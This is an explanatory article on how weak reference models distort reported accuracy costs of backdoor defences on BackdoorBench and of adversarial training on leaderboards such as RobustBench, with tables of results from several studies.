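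The evidence for Input-Aware is incomplete. Lowering the learning rate at epochs 30, 60 and 90 raised its unprotected accuracy from 91.21% to 93.09%, so the constant learning rate had reduced its accuracy too. But Xu and colleagues could not train a usable twin, because ten poisoned pictures already gave attack success of 17% to 46%, and training broke down with only one. They therefore make no claim about its tare.

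Three more defences tested on the WaNet twins all had a higher tare on annealed models than on unannealed ones. FT-SAM behaved like ordinary fine-tuning, with a tare of −2.14 points on unannealed models and +1.09 on annealed ones. SAU's tare rose from −0.15 to +2.88. SAU tends to leave models at about 91.4% accuracy, which is close to where the unannealed ones start, so their accuracy seems unaffected. I-BAU's tare rose from 0.23 points to 5.00 in one set of results and 2.76 in another, so the size of its increase is unclear.

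### Predictions that failed

Xu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates. With 5% of the data poisoned, annealing again made accuracy retention look worse than published for both attacks and all three defences. The apparent accuracy gain from fine-tuning against WaNet shrank from 4.11 points to 1.45.

At a 1% poisoning rate, most of the attacks failed. BadNets did not reach 90% attack success with any seed under either schedule, and WaNet without annealing did so with only two of five seeds. Xu and colleagues discarded those results under a rule they had set in advance. Because each of their four predictions covered both poisoning rates, they recorded all four as failures, even though the 5% results agreed with the first three. The published accuracy loss remains untested at 1%, so these results don't suggest that the effect disappears at that rate.

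Defences do not always bring every model to the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, fine-pruning left the groups of twins up to 5.01 points apart. On VGG19-BN, fine-tuning left the unannealed twins at 91.72% and the annealed ones at 90.44%, although the annealed twins had started about three points ahead.

Training length gave a more mixed result. Xu and colleagues trained BadNets models for 30 epochs with a complete cosine schedule, so the learning rate did decay. The twins reached 89.35%, compared with 93.76% after 100 epochs. On the poisoned models, fine-tuning appeared to gain 1.96 points after the short run and lose 0.98 after the long one. Annealing therefore doesn't guarantee a sound reference if the run is too short. A third set of twins was trained for 60 epochs. After fine-tuning, individual twins across the three sets still differed by up to 1.78 points, slightly more than the 1.61 allowed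 by the fixed-level prediction.

Poison damage also produced a false accuracy gain. BackdoorBench trains the model for the clean-label attack Sig with cosine annealing, which decays the learning rate, but the undefended model reached only 84.58%, more than nine points below a model trained with almost no poison. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 6.16 points to 90.74%, still about three points short of the 93.76% that the nearly unpoisoned model kept after the same defence.

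Xu and colleagues also expected more poison to raise the published accuracy loss from defences, but with BadNets the loss fell. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.36 points when 5% of the data was poisoned and by 0.52 when 20% was, while the gap between the unprotected model and its twin grew from 1.17 points to 3.58. They then predicted the same fall for Blended and for LF, an attack with a smooth, faint trigger, but the losses from fine-tuning and NAD rose. Only after seeing all three sets of results did Xu and colleagues work out that heavier poisoning lowers the published loss only if it harms the unprotected model more than the defended one.

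### The schedules were public

BackdoorBench disclosed these settings in the supplement to its 2022 paper. Wu and colleagues state there that they use cosine annealing "except for training-controllable attack", meaning attacks in which the attacker also runs the training. The same table lists 100 epochs for CIFAR-10 and learning-rate steps at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400 for WaNet and for Input-Aware's classifier, so a careful reader could work out that the rate never falls. The disclosure does not cover BPP, which was not yet among the eight attacks.

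Wu and colleagues say they used the values recommended in each attack's original paper, where there were any, and kept each method's settings the same across experiments for fairness. That is sensible for most settings, but a step schedule has to suit the length of the run. Combining the original steps with the benchmark's standard 100 epochs produced a training schedule that the attacks' inventors had not used.

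One can still defend the result as realistic. Wu and colleagues later grouped BPP with WaNet and Input-Aware as attacks in which the attacker runs the training, and such an attacker may hand over a model in any condition. Xu and colleagues accept that a defender who receives an under-trained model gains accuracy by fine-tuning it, and that the published change in accuracy is the right figure for that defender.

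An attacker has little reason to stop training before the learning rate decays, because the decay gave WaNet higher clean accuracy and a more reliable backdoor. Nguyen and Tran's WaNet model had 94.15% clean accuracy, about four points higher than the average for Xu and colleagues' models with BackdoorBench's standard settings. The shortened run is a better explanation for the weak starting point than anything a real attacker would be likely to do.

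Even when the defender really does gain accuracy, the gain does not measure how much accuracy is lost by removing a backdoor. Twin models with no working backdoor gained 1.84 points from the same defences, well over half of what the poisoned WaNet models gained. The BackdoorBox toolkit's default fine-tuning also raised clean accuracy by 8.24 points on its unannealed WaNet models without removing the backdoor from any of them.

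The gain also distorts comparisons between attacks. With BackdoorBench's standard schedules, the three defences appear to reduce accuracy by about four points less on WaNet than on BadNets. With cosine annealing for both, the difference is 1.2 points.

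## Comparisons across attacks, leaderboards and papers

A weak reference does the most harm when people compare accuracy losses measured on different models. Readers do this when they compare the abstracts of two papers, or look along a row of a leaderboard to see which attack can be removed with the least loss of accuracy. The reference accuracy cancels out when two defences start from the same model, but not in these comparisons.

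### The same attack in seven papers

BadNets on CIFAR-10 is the closest this field has to a common test. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example. Its method, PGBD, fine-tunes a backdoored model on a few clean images while penalising any movement of an image's internal representation towards the target class. The table lists the clean accuracy of the paper's unprotected BadNets model and of six others.

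| Source | Unprotected BadNets model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Koren and colleagues (ABL) | WideResNet-16-1, 10% poisoned, 100 epochs, no augmentation | 85.43% |
| Li, Lyu and colleagues (NAD) | WideResNet-16-1 | 85.65% |
| Wu and colleagues (BackdoorBench) | PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoned, 100 epochs, augmentation | 91.32% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 11 seeds | PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoned, 100 epochs, BackdoorBench's recipe | 91.64% |
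| Zhu and colleagues (FT-SAM) | PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoned | 91.82% |
| Adithya A and colleagues (PGBD) | PreAct-ResNet18, 1% poisoned | 92.34% |
| Wu and Wang (ANP) | ResNet-18 | 93.73% |

The starting accuracies differ by up to 8.3 points, although the attack and the dataset have the same names throughout. Much of that gap comes from the small WideResNet, but the training recipe and the amount of poison matter even when the network stays the same. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% BadNets poison reached 89.54% after 30 epochs and 91.62% after 100.

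The reported change in accuracy from a single defence varies just as much. On BadNets, NAD lowered accuracy by 4.48 points in its own paper and by 2.10 in Xu and colleagues' tests, but raised it by 0.30 in those of Adithya A and colleagues. These papers also ran NAD with different settings, so the choice of reference does not explain the whole spread.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 points in Xu and colleagues' tests, from 91.64% to 90.63%. PGBD lowered it by 1.68 points in its own paper, from 92.34% to 90.66%. The two defended models differ by about three images out of 10,000, but a reader comparing the drops, rounded to 1 and 2 points, would think fine-tuning was better. Nearly all of the difference between the drops comes from the models' starting accuracy.

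The equal final accuracies also do not show that the defences are equally good. PGBD was tested at a tenth of the poisoning rate, and at that rate BackdoorBench's unprotected model had 93.14% accuracy. PGBD's unprotected model started about 0.8 points lower. Measured from 93.14%, PGBD's final accuracy would be a drop of 2.48 points.

When Adithya A and colleagues ran both defences on the same model, fine-tuning finished at 92.66% accuracy, exactly 2 points above PGBD. The comparison across papers had put the difference in accuracy loss at only 0.67 points. Fine-tuning also left attack success at 8.43%, compared with 0.82% for PGBD, so the choice is a trade-off between accuracy and security.

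Combined scores don't solve the problem, because papers define them differently. Adithya A and colleagues use a "defense efficacy measure" that clips accuracy gains to zero, as DER does, but divides the falls in accuracy and attack success by their starting values. PGBD's BadNets result scores 0.99 on this measure but 0.93 on DER, mainly because the attack succeeded only 88.93% of the time before the defence, so even a perfect defence could not score above 0.945 on DER.

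### What papers report

Many papers do not report clean accuracy. In their survey of 183 defences, Abad and colleagues found that clean accuracy was reported for about 48% of those published at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences. Attack success rate was reported more often, for about 65% and 80% respectively. Some omissions are reasonable, since a defence that only flags suspicious inputs does not change the model's parameters, and a false-alarm rate is more useful for evaluating it. This reason does not apply to defences that change the model.

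The set-ups vary too. According to the survey, most defences were tested on three datasets and one to three types of model, against one to five attacks. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%, but a tenth of the papers used 20%. Papers usually compared their method with five or six others, though a few compared it with none.

The papers do share a narrow and ageing set of tests. CIFAR-10 and MNIST dominate, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021, as does ABL, the newest of the five defences most often used for comparison. ABL's measured effect on accuracy on BadNets ranges from a small gain to a loss of more than 11 points.

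Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences themselves, on datasets of increasing difficulty. NAD was the best overall on CIFAR-100 but badly damaged accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which filters the training data, stopped the attacks on ImageNet-1K while keeping accuracy high. A small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about larger problems, even when the reference is sound.

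About 80% of the surveyed papers came with source code, so researchers can usually rerun a rival method instead of copying its published figure. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench partly to make this easier, complaining that the lack of a standard benchmark was causing "unfair comparisons or unreliable conclusions". It includes 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 tested attack-defence pairs. They say they used only basic training settings, without extra tricks, to measure every method fairly.

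Comparisons between attacks remain unreliable even on a shared benchmark, because each attack has its own unprotected model. In BackdoorBench, the models for three attacks finish training before their learning rate has fallen.

### Comparing attacks on a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues compared the accuracy of unprotected models on BackdoorBench's public leaderboard for every combination of dataset, network and poisoning rate up to 5%. In 30 of the 31 combinations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware had the least accurate models of all the attacks listed. The comparison leaves out the 10% rate because clean-label attacks damage their own models so much at that rate.

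On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the three attacks averaged 2.1 points lower than under the other attacks with PreAct-ResNet18, and 4.9 points lower with the transformer ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, the gap was between 5.9 and 10.0 points, depending on the network. It was small or reversed on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs on which almost every model scores close to the maximum. Xu and colleagues changed the schedule only on ResNets and VGG19-BN, so they did not test whether the missing annealing causes the transformer's low accuracy.

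The next table shows how this affects a comparison between attacks. It gives Xu and colleagues' results for fine-tuning against six attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Attack | Unprotected accuracy | After fine-tuning | Reported cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sig | 84.58% | 90.7% | −6.16 |
| WaNet | 90.05% | 93.2% | −3.14 |
| BPP | 91.10% | 93.3% | −2.22 |
| Blended | 93.41% | 92.8% | +0.62 |
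| Trojan | 93.30% | 92.4% | +0.86 |
| BadNets | 91.64% | 90.6% | +1.01 |

The reported accuracy loss from defence is by far the smallest for Sig and the largest for BadNets. Yet the two defended models are almost equally accurate, and both are clearly less accurate than the other four. Reported losses vary by more than 7 points across the six attacks, while final accuracies vary by less than 3. Fine-tuning also failed to bring attack success down to 5% in most of the Blended and Trojan models, so most of these models lost a little accuracy without having the backdoor removed.

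PGBD's paper contains a similar reversal. Of these three attacks on CIFAR-10, BadNets caused PGBD's largest accuracy loss (1.68 points, against 1.44 for WaNet and 1.06 for Input-Aware), but the BadNets model still finished with the highest accuracy (90.66%, against 88.54% for WaNet and 89.43% for Input-Aware). Adithya A and colleagues generated their backdoored models with BackdoorBench's code, and their WaNet and Input-Aware models started 2 to 3 points below the others, so the same schedules are probably the cause.

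However, a low starting accuracy does not always lead to a gain. On the public leaderboard at 10% poisoning, the accuracies for eleven attacks span 31.0 points without a defence and only 3.5 after fine-tuning. In the approximation *D* = *a* + *sR*, *s* is therefore about 0.01, so the starting accuracy has almost no effect on the final one. One very inaccurate model, from the LIRA attack, accounts for most of the 31 points, but excluding that model raises *s* to only 0.06.

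BadNets is an exception to this pattern. Its leaderboard model starts with about the same low accuracy as WaNet's, but fine-tuning lowers it further. Among the five attacks whose models were annealed and not badly damaged, Xu and colleagues estimate *s* at 1.26, which would mean that fine-tuning preserves or even widens differences in starting accuracy. The estimate is fragile because they grouped the attacks after seeing the results, and because the four attacks other than BadNets start within 0.59 points of each other. Still, BadNets suggests that a published accuracy loss should not be corrected from the starting accuracy alone.

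### The clip on the leaderboard

DER hides most of these gains. The leaderboard gives accuracies and attack success rates but not DER, so Xu and colleagues calculated it for five defences that retrain the model. DER clipped an accuracy gain to zero in 13 of the 15 pairings of these defences with the three un-annealed attacks, but in none of the 25 pairings with the five healthy annealed attacks.

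Each of those pairs is based on a single trained model, but repeated runs showed the same pattern. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, the clip applied in 58 of 65 runs on un-annealed models and in 13 of 195 on healthy ones, all 13 with fine-pruning. It also applied in 22 of 25 runs against Sig, whose training is annealed but whose poison damages the model. So the clip applies when a model starts with low accuracy that the defence can repair, whether the training schedule or the poison lowered it.

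These models therefore lose no points for accuracy when DER is averaged over attacks. Removing the clip would inflate the scores further, adding an average of 1.54 DER points, on a scale of 100, for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on un-annealed WaNet models.

Xu and colleagues suggest measuring every attack against the same well-trained clean model instead. With that reference, the average accuracy loss across the three defences on WaNet is 0.59 points for un-annealed models and 0.77 for annealed ones. Measured against each model's own starting accuracy, the same results were gains of 3.07 and 0.25 points. The common reference almost eliminates the effect of the schedule in this test. The loss on BadNets is 3.03 points with this reference, because it includes the accuracy that the poison destroyed and the defences did not restore.

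### Published claims that depend on the fault

To find out how much the un-annealed models had influenced other research, Xu and colleagues collected 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench. They read in full the 48 that proposed a defence for models with an existing backdoor, and checked whether any claim about clean accuracy depended on WaNet, BPP or Input-Aware. Thirteen of the 48 had reused the benchmark's unprotected models. In at least seven, older defences appeared to gain about two points on WaNet and Input-Aware, and none of the papers mentioned that the models were under-trained.

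The FST defence paper explains in an appendix that it lowered WaNet's learning rate because a high one would make the attack collapse, but it does not go on to connect the learning rate with the accuracy gains in its own tables.

Two papers claimed little or no loss of accuracy, and both claims depended decisively on the un-annealed models. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, one of the two, introduced TSBD, which uses unlearning to choose which weights to reset to zero, then fine-tunes the model.

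TSBD's average accuracy gain over eight attacks is 0.36 points, which includes gains of 2.39 on Input-Aware and 2.01 on WaNet. Without those two attacks, TSBD averages 91.21% and the unprotected models average 91.46%, a loss of 0.25 points. Ordinary fine-tuning adds 1.84 points to the accuracy of never-poisoned WaNet models. Subtracting that amount from each of those two gains, with all eight attacks included, also gives an average loss, of 0.10 points.

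That average includes another weak reference besides the un-annealed models. TSBD gained 5.93 points on Sig, where the poison had damaged the unprotected model. Leaving out Sig alone would turn the average gain into a loss of about 0.44 points, a bigger change than leaving out WaNet and Input-Aware together. Leaving out all three attacks would give an average loss of about 1.5 points over the remaining five.

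The other paper introduced CLIP-guided backdoor defence (CGD, 2025). CGD uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to separate suspicious training pictures from clean ones, and then fine-tunes the backdoored model on the clean ones. The paper reports that CGD improved clean accuracy by 3.4% on WaNet and 3.6% on Input-Aware, and attributes the gains to unlearning the poisoned pictures.

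Xu and colleagues reran both methods with their released code on WaNet models, with and without annealing, using five seeds each. The table gives the drop in accuracy in points, with gains as negative numbers.

| Method | Learning rate of the original model | Cost on poisoned models | Cost on never-poisoned twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBD | Constant | −2.90 | −1.11 |
| TSBD | Cosine annealing | +0.43 | +2.59 |
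| CGD | Constant | −3.69 | −2.43 |
| CGD | Cosine annealing | −1.00 | +0.41 |

Both methods reproduced their published gains on the un-annealed models, but they also raised the accuracy of twins that had no backdoor. The twins' gain was 38% as large as the poisoned models' gain for TSBD and 66% as large for CGD. With annealing, both methods lowered the twins' accuracy, and neither had a clear effect on the accuracy of the poisoned models (the 95% confidence intervals were −0.61 to +1.47 for TSBD and −2.10 to +0.10 for CGD).

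In TSBD, resetting the weights reduced the un-annealed WaNet models' accuracy to 78.0%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 92.94%. That much retraining gives the models ample opportunity to make up for whatever the original training lacked.

Xu and colleagues had to choose some settings for these reruns. TSBD's code tries eleven values for the share of weights to reset and does not select one. They first used the last value, which destroyed the network, and then switched to the default in the TSBD paper. The un-annealed poisoned models gained accuracy and the annealed twins lost it at nine of the eleven values, so the result does not depend on using the default. For CGD, they poisoned 10% of the data, while the CGD paper used 5%.

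The evidence about a third paper, Proactive defensive backdoor (PDB, 2024), is weaker. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, PDB's average accuracy with ViT-B/16 was higher than that of the unprotected models. All of the increase came from two attacks, WaNet (11.9 points) and BPP (10.2 points), and PDB lost accuracy on the other four.

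PDB trains its own model from the start, so it does not repair an under-trained one. Any false gain would come from comparing a well-trained model with a badly trained one, as with ABL. The size of PDB's gains fits this explanation, because the three attacks' models are 11.3 points below the others on the leaderboard for this dataset and network. But the learning rate does fall once during training on Tiny ImageNet, and with VGG19-BN the three attacks' models start higher than the others. Nobody has retrained the ViT models with a better schedule, so the cause of PDB's gains remains a guess.

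### Different clean-data budgets

Two published accuracy losses may not be comparable even when both are measured against the same sound baseline, because defenders had different amounts of clean data. ANP's main results use 1% of the training set, NAD's and FT-SAM's use 5%, and Neural Cleanse's use 10%.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this alone by defending ten ResNet-18 models that had never been poisoned, changing only the clean-data budget. Fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels in the pruned layer before retraining. The last column gives the number of matching poisoned models from which fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

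| Clean-data budget | Fine-pruning cost in points | Fine-tuning cost in points | Backdoors removed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

On models without a backdoor, fine-pruning's accuracy loss fell from nearly four points to almost zero across the range of budgets, so backdoor removal cannot explain the difference. On the poisoned models, the loss fell from 3.80 points to −0.05 over the same range. The papers that introduced the main repair methods report losses of between 0.2 and 3.6 points, and changing the budget alone can move fine-pruning's loss across almost that whole range.

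The number of epochs stayed the same, so a larger data budget also meant more training. With 1% of the data, fine-pruning has 500 images and few parameter updates to repair the network after pruning. Using all 50,000 images gives it a hundred times as many updates, and it can recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning behaves differently because it starts with an intact network. A small budget hardly changes the model, so it loses little accuracy but keeps its backdoor. A moderate budget changes the model enough to lower its accuracy somewhat, and a large one lets accuracy recover. Among the smaller budgets, the one that lost the least accuracy therefore also removed no backdoors. A paper that reports an accuracy loss without the budget and the attack success rate omits most of what a reader needs to interpret that loss.

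### How much the comparisons change

A better reference matters little for ranking defences, which is the most common use of a benchmark. The reference's accuracy cancels when defences are compared, so only clipping can change their order.

Xu and colleagues checked this on the public leaderboard by recalculating DER for every attack against BackdoorBench's normally trained clean model, which has 93.65% accuracy. Among twelve defences on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, ANP, ABL, I-BAU and fine-tuning kept the top four places. NAD rose from seventh to fifth and Neural Cleanse fell from fifth to seventh, but their original scores differed by only 0.35 points out of 100. The bottom two defences, originally 0.05 points apart, also swapped places. On CIFAR-100, none of the thirteen defences changed rank.

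Few headline claims depend on the fault either. The problem appears in two papers out of 48, and in each case Xu and colleagues trace it to a particular sentence about accuracy. They stress that TSBD, CGD and PDB all have other evidence in their favour. A defence that greatly reduces attack success is still useful if it actually lowers accuracy by one point instead of raising it slightly.

The count of two is nevertheless a poor estimate of how many papers have a weak reference. One person classified all 48 papers without a second reader, and another 11 papers could not be obtained. More importantly, the audit covered only one fault in three attacks of one benchmark. It did not cover references trained without augmentation, such as the one that made ABL appear to improve accuracy, or references damaged by poison, such as the Sig model that contributed most to TSBD's average gain.

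## Weak baselines in adversarial training research

Research on adversarial examples also suffered from weak baselines, and researchers measured the effect as early as 2020. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an attacker changes very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for this change after the model is trained, so the attack needs no poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the usual rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

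Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the network on attacked pictures. It looks for the parameters *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of Σᵢ [max over *δ* of ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)],

where *xᵢ* is a picture, *yᵢ* its label, *δ* a change within the limit and ℓ the loss. The inner search usually takes several small steps that raise the loss, bringing any colour value that has moved too far back to the limit after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). The network then learns to classify the changed pictures correctly. Madry and colleagues introduced the plain version in 2017, and dozens of papers have since proposed improvements to it.

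### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks often get worse on test images if they train for longer, which ordinary networks rarely do. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the network kept improving on attacked training images. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%.

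A baseline can therefore be weak because it trained for too long. The three BackdoorBench attacks had the opposite fault, since their training ended before the learning rate fell. Cosine annealing fixed that problem but did not help in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that networks trained with it still got worse towards the end, and that their best robust accuracy was below the peak reached by cutting the learning rate suddenly.

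Some new methods stopped training early while the plain baseline did not, which distorted comparisons. The released code for TRADES, a 2019 method with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. The reported robust accuracy was 56.6%, but it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end.

Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% accuracy against the attack from the TRADES paper, about a point more than TRADES. Against the researchers' own, slightly stronger attack, TRADES scored 55.0%, while plain training scored 56.8% at its best point and 48.6% at the end. So TRADES was 6.4 points ahead or 1.8 points behind, depending on when plain training stopped.

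Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training. They chose the stopping point using test results, which favours the model, but the advantage seems small. When they instead used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point for a PreAct-ResNet18, its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points below the best on the test set.

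### Weight decay and a second unfair comparison

Early stopping did not explain all of the improvement, since plain training in Rice and colleagues' code did better than in the original paper even without it. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, batch size from 32 to 256 and the main learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3. Four methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only two used early stopping.

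Researchers measured the effect of weight decay by training WideResNet-34-10 networks with plain adversarial training and varying only the weight decay. They tested each network with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
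| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy under PGD differed by 7.15 points, but clean accuracy differed by only 0.27, so checking the baseline's clean accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Overfitting at the end of training cannot explain the gap in robust accuracy, because Pang and colleagues used the best checkpoint from each run. Lowering the learning rate earlier, before the networks with less weight decay began to overfit, did not close the gap.

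Weight decay affects the comparison between TRADES and plain adversarial training. The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain adversarial training. Pang and colleagues ran both methods with both values on the same network. The table gives TRADES's lead in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points.

| | TRADES with 0.0002 | TRADES with 0.0005 |
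|---|---|---|
| Plain training with 0.0002 | +2.22 | +5.11 |
| Plain training with 0.0005 | −1.25 | +1.64 |

With equal weight decay, TRADES is about two points more robust than plain training and about two points less accurate on clean data. With unequal weight decay, it can look five points better or more than a point worse. Early stopping had removed one unfair advantage that TRADES had, but the difference in weight decay then put it at a disadvantage.

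The correction was large enough to change the published rankings. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on a larger network with the higher weight decay, it reached 54.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.74% for the best earlier method without extra data. Equal tuning therefore removed much but not all of the apparent progress.

### Augmentation with a tuned baseline

The measured benefit of data augmentation also depends on when the baseline stops training. *AROID* (2023), which proposes a way to choose augmentations for each image during training, tests cutout. It reports the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 both at its best point and at the end of training.

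| Training | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.2% | 46.6% |
| With cutout | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| Gain from cutout | 0.6 points | 4.4 points |

Cutout seems to add 4.4 points if the networks with and without it both train to the end, but only 0.6 if both stop at their best point. Most of its benefit here comes from preventing the late decline, which early stopping also prevents. Rice and colleagues found the same on a smaller network, where the best result with cutout was no better than the best result without it.

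*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) later showed that augmentation can still help a well-tuned baseline when combined with weight averaging, which uses an average of the network's parameters from different points in training. The resulting model reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without external data, 2.93 points above the previous best. How much a method helps may therefore depend on which sound baseline it is added to.

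Most adversarial training already includes basic augmentation such as crops and flips. When *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested training without it, robust accuracy fell and its decline late in training got worse. A baseline without basic augmentation would therefore exaggerate the benefit of any new method that includes it.

### What the standard leaderboard controls

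Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, which became the field's standard leaderboard. They fixed the limit on the attacker's changes and tested every model with AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. They also excluded some types of model, such as those that give random answers, that often make attacks fail without being more robust.

A strong standard attack matters because a weak one can hide how much robustness a method loses. Pang and colleagues tested a technique that weakens the attacks used in training by stopping them early. On a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.52% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD by less than one percentage point. The drop was about twice as large under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

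Models on the leaderboard can differ in training recipe, amount of data and network size. Croce and colleagues list each model's architecture and mark the use of extra data, which they say gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. But all the models share one ranking, so a higher rank does not show that the training method itself is better.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained this model, a WideResNet-70-16, with 50 million synthetic images. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, yet the leaderboard lists the model as using no extra data, so synthetic images evidently do not count as extra data.

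The second-placed model on RobustBench adds an operation called MeanSparse to the first-placed network. Under AutoAttack, this appears to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. However, a different attack reduced it to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's 42.67%. RobustBench uses the lower figure because it ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

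The highest AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 75.28%, for a MeanSparse model with 93.6% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, perhaps because of the same ranking rule. Both models are WideResNet-94-16 networks, much deeper and wider than the WideResNet-34-10 in Pang and colleagues' main tests.

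The 75.28% result is about 21 points above Pang and colleagues' best TRADES model, but the leaderboard cannot show how much of that came from better training methods. Extra data clearly helps, since 500,000 additional images with automatically assigned labels raised the best robust accuracy in Rice and colleagues' tests from 53.3% to 59.8%. Extra images also make it less important when training stops, as *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* found with 20 million synthetic images. A baseline trained without extra images is therefore weaker and more sensitive to when training stops.

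### The accuracy price of robustness

Comparing robust accuracy with a rival method shows whether a new defence is an improvement, but measuring how much the defence reduces clean accuracy requires an ordinary model as the reference. Papers usually omit this model, so Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of several ordinary ones.

Adversarial training normally starts with a new network, so every point missing from the ordinary model's accuracy makes the reported cost one point smaller.

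The choice of baseline can greatly change how much accuracy adversarial training appears to sacrifice. Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 82.52% clean accuracy, while Schwarzschild and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.96% with augmentation and 87.10% without it. The drop is 12.44 points from the first baseline but only 4.58 from the second, so the weaker baseline understates the loss by almost two thirds.

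An earlier version of Bunzel's own work contained a more extreme example, in which an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 21.08 points more clean accuracy than an ordinary one. The ordinary model's listed accuracy was wrong, and Bunzel replaced it with 93.02%. No CIFAR-10 model in the corrected results is more than 0.40 points above its matched reference, so the old figure must have been over 20 points too low. The new figure is still about two points below what Schwarzschild and colleagues got from this architecture.

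Smaller errors may remain because, for many large networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version and used a related architecture instead. One WideResNet-70-16, trained against a weaker type of attack, has 95.51% clean accuracy. Its reference is an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34%, so robustness appears to raise accuracy by 0.17 points. But Bunzel also lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, likewise smaller than the defended network, with 96.0%. Using that as the reference would give a loss of 0.49 points.

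A baseline can also be too strong. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested against the standard attack, clean accuracy averages 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model on record. That gap includes differences in architecture, so it overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. For the 41 models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, the average loss is 7.92 points.

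The CIFAR-100 results seem to contain an error that overstates the drop in clean accuracy. Bunzel puts the MeanSparse model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. The drop would be 5.62 points against the 80.75% that Bunzel lists for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The average drop over exact matches, 13.96 points, is therefore safer to use than the overall average of 17.47.

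For ImageNet, Bunzel always compared models with exactly the same architecture but took the ordinary models' accuracy from an older training recipe, although a better one was available. The average accuracy loss of 8.52 points is therefore probably too low.

### A weak rival and a weak input

Weak baselines have been a problem in other fields too. In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar pictures close together, many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and equally careful tuning, and found that they performed about equally well.

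Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, showed a similar pattern. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) could reproduce only 7 of 18 neural methods. Simple methods with well-chosen settings often beat 6 of those 7.

In all these cases, the weak baseline was a competing method. Tuning the competitor as carefully as the new method corrects the comparison and usually closes much of the gap. The new method's score does not change, because it does not depend on the competitor.

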